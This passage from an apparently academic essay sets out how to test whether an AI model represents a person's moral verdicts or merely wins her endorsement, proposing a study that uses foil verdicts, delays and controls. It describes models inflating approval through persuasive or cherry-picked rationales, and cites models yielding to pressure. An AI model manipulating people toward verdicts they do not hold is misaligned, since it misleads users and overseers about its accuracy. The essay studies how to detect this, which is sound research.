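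The problem is especially clear in what Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls anticipatory representation, where politicians act on what they expect voters to reward at the next election. Voters can change their minds before then, so a politician can succeed by guessing what they will want or by influencing it. A model trained to win endorsement can succeed in the same two ways. Mansbridge argues against judging such representatives by counting preferences, and proposes criteria that concern deliberation and the political system as a whole. *Constituency Deliberation* (2015) describes how deliberative theories try to escape the constituency paradox by singling out representatives who educate their constituents.

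That only helps if someone can tell education from manipulation. Disch judges legitimacy by reflexivity, which roughly means that people can examine and challenge the process that shaped their preferences. This idea and Saward's "certain conditions" suggest some practical questions to ask about a single "yes" from Ilse.

**Would she still accept the verdict after hearing the best case against it?** The opposing argument might be that buyers need to know the light lasts three hours to decide whether to return it. If she drops her "yes" at once, it probably depended on hearing only one side. The two arguments have to be equally good, though, or the check will only show which one the model wrote better. If she agrees with whichever argument she read last, she probably has no settled view.

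**Would she still accept it some time later?** A delay removes the effects of politeness and of a well-turned phrase she has since forgotten, but other effects can last. Those of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots were still measurable after two weeks. If she goes back to a 2, that doesn't prove manipulation, because she may have forgotten a relevant fact. The researcher should therefore remind her of the facts but not of the argument.

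**Would she still accept it if she knew how the model produced the rationale?** The model may have chosen the verdict first and looked for reasons afterward, or written a dozen rationales and shown her the one most likely to get a "yes". Ilse can assess the argument's claims for herself, whoever wrote it and why. But she has to trust that it leaves out nothing important, and how the model produced it bears on whether she should. Some people will also dismiss a sound argument just because a machine wrote it, so a researcher learns more from a "yes" that survives disclosure than from one that is withdrawn.

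No single check is enough, because a one-sided argument can have lasting effects, and a person can know how a rationale came about and still lack important information. If she still says "yes" after all the checks, it is reasonable to treat "acceptable" as her considered view and the 2 as what she thought at first. If she returns to her original view, the 2 should count. If she keeps changing her mind, the developer should record her as undecided and publish neither verdict in her name.

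Even a "yes" that passes every check shows only that the model gave her a good reason to change her mind about one case, not that it predicted her well. For the conversations she will never see, the developer would need a model that can predict what she would conclude if she were given good reasons.

### Predicting what she would think after deliberation

This suggests a compromise between the two arguments. The model could predict what Ilse would conclude after learning the facts and hearing both sides, rather than her first reaction. Fulay and colleagues mention a well-known earlier version of the idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004), which would align AI with the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to deliberate. The compromise would answer Burke's complaint about deciding before discussing, and it would keep the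 authority with Ilse, at least in principle.

Researchers can test such predictions against the results of real deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* did this with the South Korean panel on nuclear reactors. The panel answered surveys before receiving any information, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day session. Six current models simulated the same stages with 498 agents each. The table shows what share of those who took a side favored resuming construction.

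| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. A forecast that the panel would not change its mind would have missed the final share by 2.2 points, while the closest simulation missed it by 10.1. All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, so a lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain the simulations' errors.

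The agents also did not respond to arguments in a very human way. The researchers gave each one an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own earlier statement, 81 to 93% of agents switched sides. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. This matters because deliberation is supposed to work by exposing people to what others think.

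The comparison has limits. Each agent was given only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, while a model of Ilse would also have her principle and a dozen ratings. Giving the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the results closer to the panel, but mostly because the agents stuck to the side they were given. The real session also had experts and moderators, which the simulation lacked. The total can also stay stable even if many people switch in opposite directions. The organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether a model could have predicted who would change their mind, which a developer would need to know about Ilse.

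Predicted deliberation also makes it easier to dismiss her. If she objects to a verdict, the developer can reply that she would agree if she thought about it longer, as a trustee can appeal to interests that voters don't recognize. That reply is legitimate only if the developer has had a sample of people think about it longer and found that the model predicts their conclusions better than their own first ratings do. In the Korean comparison, no model came close to doing this for the group as a whole.

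## How can one study run both tests and detect inflated endorsement?

Suppose a company shows Ilse and other stakeholders a model's verdicts, each with a rationale, and they accept 82% of the verdicts. The company can't tell how well the model represents them until it knows how often they would have accepted the opposite verdicts. Older experiments in psychology and survey research suggest that they might often have done so.

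### People accept views that are not theirs

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A paper slip then stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions of some statements. An experimenter asked the participants to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. A person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

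Participants corrected about 47% of the reversed answers, either immediately or when the experimenter explained the trick. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Strong opinions only partly protected against this, since participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9.

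Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested it online before a presidential election in Argentina. The researchers moved some of the participants' answers just past the midpoint, and participants left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers uncorrected. Participants were less confident in the altered answers, even the ones they didn't correct, and their voting intentions did not change significantly. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made US voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, extended the method to religious attitudes.

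In a recent version, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online annotators chose the better of two responses written by language models, then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected. They objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps. But the swaps were probably harder to notice than a false claim about one's own morals, because the texts were unfamiliar and annotators could not see the two responses side by side when they explained their choice.

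People who accept a false answer may have noticed that it was false. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs, and the researchers swapped eight choices per person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately, and 92% when counting those they identified after the researchers explained the experiment. Of the ten participants who never objected during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choices they hadn't made. In a second experiment, with faces, participants did not report 26% of the swaps even after the explanation. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that most people who accepted a false rating could still reproduce their original one.

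Ilse might therefore say yes to a verdict she knows is wrong because she assumes the researcher wants her to agree. Her yes raises the endorsement rate whether she is persuaded or only being polite. She has more reason to object than these participants did, because she knows the verdict comes from a model, while they thought they were looking at their own answers. But she may object less if the model seems competent. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

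People also accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and hopes. A week later, each received a personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book. Of the 39 students, 34 rated the sketch 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics.

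The students' judgments of individual statements were more informative. All but one student accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted just five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but rated the questionnaire behind it a 4.

A rationale as vague as "You value honesty, but you know that people sometimes face difficult situations" would suit Ilse, Jonas and Karin equally well. A verdict on a particular case can't be this vague, because the seller's message is either acceptable or not. Flattery may also inflate endorsement, since *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people considered made-up AI predictions about themselves more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive.

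A third problem is acquiescence, the habit of answering "yes" or "agree" whatever the question. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, gave people either a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation, and asked whether it was true. On one online panel, belief in the claims was 12 percentage points higher when people expressed it by answering "true" rather than "false". On a higher-quality panel, the difference was 5 points. This difference equals the share of people who answer "true" to everything, if everyone else answers consistently.

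### What an endorsement rate is made of

A researcher can measure these effects by showing people foils, which are verdicts that contradict their independent ratings, and checking whether they accept those too. If Ilse gave the bicycle-light conversation a 2, "acceptable" is a foil for her.

As in the formula used earlier for training on approval, *p* is the share of verdicts that match people's independent ratings, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which people accept matching and contradicting verdicts. Out of all verdicts, people accept a share *pa* that match and a share (1 − *p*)*b* that don't, so

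endorsement rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*).

A model that was always wrong would still score *b*. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the rating (*p*) | 70% | 70% |
| Matching verdicts accepted (*a*) | 80% | 92% |
| Contradicting verdicts accepted (*b*) | 30% | 60% |
| Gap (*a* − *b*) | 50 points | 32 points |
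| Endorsement rate | 65% | 82% |
| Accepted verdicts that match | 86% | 78% |

The rationale raises the endorsement rate by 17 points without making the model more accurate. A perfectly accurate model that showed its verdicts without rationales would get only 80% endorsement, less than this model gets with rationales. Even a model that chose its verdicts by tossing a coin would get 76% endorsement with such rationales.

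About 8 of the 17 points come from matching verdicts. This part of the rise may be harmless, because a good rationale can help Ilse recognise her own view. The other 9 come from contradicting verdicts and are endorsement inflation, unless the rationales taught people something that justified changing their minds.

The company can't work this out from the endorsement rate alone. A rate of 65% could also come from a model that is right 90% of the time and has critical stakeholders (*a* = 0.70, *b* = 0.20), or from a model that guesses at random, like a coin toss, and has stakeholders who accept most of what they see (*a* = 0.70, *b* = 0.60).

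Acquiescence raises both acceptance rates and narrows the gap between them. If a share *q* of the answers are automatic yeses, the gap shrinks from *a* − *b* to (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*). With *q* = 0.12, the 65% in the table would become 69%, and the gap would fall from 50 points to 44.

### Two studies that come close

Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, describe a small study that used something like foils. *AI and My Values* (2026) first reported the study. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month. Four AI personas then answered dilemmas in each person's name, and the person rated the answers without knowing which persona had written them. One persona drew on the person's chats, one on a survey of their values, one had those values inverted, and one was random. On personalized questions, the chat-based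 persona reached 77% alignment and the inverted one 25%.

This 52-point gap is encouraging because it suggests people can tell a good imitation from a reversed one. But participants judged whole personas rather than verdicts on cases they had already rated. Some also changed their view of themselves after reading the AI's reasons for its description of their values, and 5 of the 20 preferred that description to their own survey answers. One of them had misread some of the survey questions, so the AI's description was probably more accurate in that case.

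A larger experiment varied decisions and reasons separately. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor recommended the decision the person's values favored and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite decision, much as the model did when it quoted Ilse's principle to defend the seller.

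Participants most often wanted to ask the third advisor, which received 40% of their choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched them in both respects and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. This doesn't mean they agreed with it, because people may seek advice to hear another side. The researchers also inferred each person's decision from their values rather than asking for it. Still, the result suggests that foils should argue from the person's own principles, since weaker foils could make *b* misleadingly low. It also shows why participants have to be asked whether a verdict represents them, not whether they like the advisor.

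### A design that runs both tests

The numbers of conversations and weeks below are only suggestions.

1. **First ratings.** Each participant writes down a principle and rates 30 conversations from 1 to 7, without seeing anything from the model.
2. **Retest.** Two weeks later, participants rate the same conversations again, which gives the noise ceiling.
3. **Prediction test.** The model receives each person's principle and 12 of their first ratings, then predicts the other 18. The researcher compares its predictions with the actual ratings and calculates *p*.
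4. **Endorsement test.** At least a week after the retest, each participant sees verdicts on 12 of those 18 conversations. Six verdicts match the person's first rating and six are foils, in random order.
5. **Delayed answer.** A few weeks later, participants rate all 18 conversations once more, without seeing a verdict or an argument.
6. **Debriefing.** The researcher explains the foils and shows participants their own first ratings.

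In step 4, the researcher also randomly assigns each participant to one of three groups. The first group sees only verdicts, the second sees each verdict with a rationale for it, and the third sees each verdict with the best reasons on both sides. The three groups and two kinds of verdict make six combinations. A cheaper study could drop the foils from the first and third groups, but then the researcher could not tell whether people accept foils without any argument.

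The table shows a possible result, again with invented numbers. The last column gives the endorsement rate of a model that is right 70% of the time.

| What participants see | *a* | *b* | Gap | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 65% |
| Rationale for the verdict | 92% | 60% | 32 points | 82% |
| Reasons on both sides | 86% | 36% | 50 points | 71% |

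In this example, most of the extra acceptance of foils disappears when people also hear the other side. The company should therefore show reasons on both sides, even though this would lower its endorsement rate by 11 points.

A rating of 4 is neutral and has no opposite, so the researcher can't build a foil from it. Hall and colleagues excluded such answers, and a study should include a few spare conversations to replace them.

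The rationales for foils must be as good as those for matching verdicts. If the model writes weaker rationales for verdicts it doesn't predict, people will reject foils because of the writing. The same model should write both kinds, with the same instructions and at the same length, and readers who don't know which is which should then judge their quality. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used a similar check, in which 42 annotators identified the decision and the value in each reply and had to get both right at least 85% of the time. It would be useful here to check persuasiveness as well.

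Foils also differ from the model's real mistakes. A model probably makes most of its mistakes on close cases, where people have weaker views and may accept a wrong verdict more readily. With *p* = 0.7, about 30% of the foils will be verdicts that the model predicted. The researcher should calculate *b* from these alone and use that figure in the formula, because these are the errors people would see. Likewise, *a* should come from the matching verdicts that the model predicted.

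The six conversations without a verdict serve as a control, because ratings also change for reasons other than the verdict. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people had accepted a false version of their own answer, 68% of their later answers moved toward it. But 19% of the answers that nobody had altered also changed, so a researcher who looked only at the altered answers would overstate the effect.

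The delay helps separate brief effects from lasting ones. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, counterarguments weakened people's belief in non-political statements by 1.28 points on average, but only 0.75 points of that remained about seven weeks later. But even a lasting change may result from manipulation.

### How inconsistent ratings affect the gap

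Some foils will match what a person usually thinks, because her first rating was a slip. Suppose people repeat their verdict 80% of the time, so that a single rating shows their usual view about 89% of the time. If they respond to verdicts according to their usual view, then

measured gap = (0.89 − 0.11) × true gap.

A measured gap of 50 points would then correspond to a true gap of about 64. A study with careless raters could therefore find a small gap even if people are good at recognising their own views.

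One remedy is to analyze separately the cases on which a person gave the same verdict in both rating sessions. If the errors in the two sessions are unrelated, those verdicts match her usual view more than 98% of the time. But this analysis excludes about 20% of the cases, where people are least settled and perhaps easiest to persuade. The researcher should report the results with and without the excluded cases.

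### How many people does it take?

The sample size depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two acceptance rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*b*₁(1 − *b*₁) + *b*₂(1 − *b*₂)] / (*b*₁ − *b*₂)²

answers, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the rates at which people accept foils without and with a rationale. A rise from 30% to 60% needs only about 40 answers per group. A rise from 30% to 40% needs about 350.

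Showing that the gap between *a* and *b* has narrowed takes more answers, because four acceptance rates contribute error instead of two. The number of answers needed for each of the four combinations is the sum of *x*(1 − *x*) over all four rates, multiplied by 7.85 and divided by the square of the change in the gap. Detecting the fall from 50 to 32 points takes about 166 answers per combination. If *a* stays at 80% and *b* rises from 30% to 40%, the gap narrows by only 10 points, and each combination needs about 600.

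These formulas assume that each answer comes from a different person. In the design above, each participant judges six matching verdicts and six foils, and one person's answers tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ is their correlation. With *m* = 6 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2. The study then needs about 1,200 answers per combination, or 200 people in each of the three groups. If 30% of participants drop out, the study has to recruit about 860 people.

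This is probably a cautious estimate. People who say yes to everything raise *a* and *b* alike, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the resemblance between their answers. For the larger effect in the invented example, about 55 people per group would be enough, before allowing for dropouts.

### Rating first may make people defend their rating

If Ilse remembers giving the conversation a 2, she may reject "acceptable" to be consistent. That would lower *b* and hide inflation that would appear among users who had never rated anything.

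A gap of a week or more between the ratings and the verdicts helps, at the cost of more dropouts. The researcher can also add a group that sees verdicts without rating the cases first. Nobody knows which verdicts are foils for these people, but *a* and *b* can still be estimated. Let *s* be the share of the other participants who rated a case acceptable, and show each verdict to a random half of the new group. Then

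acceptance of "acceptable" = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

acceptance of "unacceptable" = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*.

Suppose *s* is 0.8 and people accept "acceptable" 70% of the time and "unacceptable" 40% of the time. Adding the two rates gives *a* + *b* = 1.10, and subtracting them gives 0.6(*a* − *b*) = 0.30, so *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.30. If these values match the results from people who rated first, rating first made little difference.

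This method requires more participants, and it doesn't work for cases where opinion is evenly split, because the two equations become the same. It also assumes that people in the majority and the minority accept verdicts at the same rates.

### Foils mislead participants

A researcher who presents a foil as the model's estimate of Ilse's view is deceiving her, and the later answers in *Self-delivered misinformation* suggest that the foil may change what she thinks. Hall and colleagues explained their trick immediately after the survey. In the design above, the researcher can't explain it until participants have given their delayed answers, so some may hold an opinion the study gave them for a few weeks. That delay is easier to justify for a question about bicycle lights than for one about abortion or an upcoming election.

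The researcher could tell participants at the start that some verdicts deliberately contradict their ratings. This removes most of the deception, but people will then read more critically than ordinary users, so *b* will be too low. In the photograph experiment, people reported more swaps as the task went on, probably for a similar reason.

Another option is to use only the model's real mistakes, which involves no deception. But if 30% of the verdicts are mistakes, collecting 600 answers about contradicting verdicts takes 2,000 verdicts, and the researcher can't choose which cases the model gets wrong. For sensitive topics, this is probably still the better choice.

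### Vague rationales and automatic yeses

To detect the Barnum effect, the researcher can show Ilse rationales that the model wrote for other people who rated the conversation as she did. If she accepts the rationale written for Jonas, who also found the message unacceptable, as readily as her own, that rationale isn't specific to him. It may still be accurate, since two people can share a reason. But if people accept strangers' rationales as often as their own across many cases, the developer shouldn't claim that the model can identify each person's reasons.

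Asking participants about each sentence of a rationale separately also helps, since Forer's students were more critical of single statements than of the whole sketch. Both remedies make the survey longer, and tired people give worse answers.

To reduce acquiescence, Cruz and colleagues recommend offering both versions of a statement and asking people to choose. The endorsement question could become "Which is closer to your view: that the message was acceptable, or that it was unacceptable?" *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* also reports that answer options specific to the topic give better measurements than "agree" and "disagree". This wording doesn't measure how people respond when a product shows them one verdict and a button to accept it, so a company planning such a product should test both wordings.

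The researcher should keep these measures rather than replace them with questions about trust. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a ranking that was assigned to it without regard to the participant's own. Participants noticed that the AI was tailoring its arguments to them, but their rankings still moved toward the AI's. The paper recommends measuring influence by how far people move from their initial judgment.

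Replacing participants with models would not help either. Wu also told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But when Wu described their choices correctly and pressed them to change their minds, the models typically gave in about 91% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but a researcher would have to show that before using them as judges.

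### People who don't answer

Suppose 70% of participants finish the study and accept 82% of the verdicts. The acceptance rate for the whole sample would be 57% if those who left would have rejected every verdict, and 87% if they would have accepted every one. The true rate is probably well inside this range, but the people who left may be the ones who found the verdicts most irritating.

Random assignment in step 4 comes after two rating sessions, so dropout can make the three groups differ only if it happens afterwards. In Rieznik and colleagues' online experiment, 33% of the participants with altered answers dropped out, compared with 27% of those without. If objecting to a foil makes people more likely to quit, the estimate of *b* from those who remain will be too high.

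The researcher can pay people mainly for finishing and can contact a random sample of those who dropped out, though both cost money. For free, the researcher can compare the first ratings of those who stayed and those who dropped out, and check whether the model predicted one group better. The choice of panel also matters. On the lower-quality panel that Cruz and colleagues used, people who claimed a postgraduate degree seemed especially prone to acquiescence, even among those who passed every attention check. The pattern disappeared on the better panel, so it probably came from careless or dishonest respondents.

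### What to report, and when one test is enough

A report on such a study should give the prediction error and *p* next to the noise ceiling, then *a*, *b* and the endorsement rate for each way of presenting verdicts, with margins of error. It should separate real mistakes from other foils and show how far the delayed ratings moved compared with the control conversations. It should also include the exact question, a sample of the rationales and the number of people who dropped out of each study group. Results should be broken down by subgroup, because a model with a good average can still lead one group to abandon its views.

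Many projects don't need all of this. A company that only wants to estimate how many users would object to a kind of answer can run just the prediction test and spend the money it saves on more ratings.

The endorsement test can be enough when people review every verdict before it takes effect. If Ilse's delegate drafts a comment and sends it only after she approves it, her approval doesn't have to carry over to cases she never sees. The delegate could still talk her into a view, so it should ask what she thinks before showing her the draft.

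A company that already runs an endorsement survey can start by adding a few foils. About 40 answers to foils with a rationale and 40 to foils without one, each from a different person, would be enough to detect a jump as large as the one from 30% to 60%.
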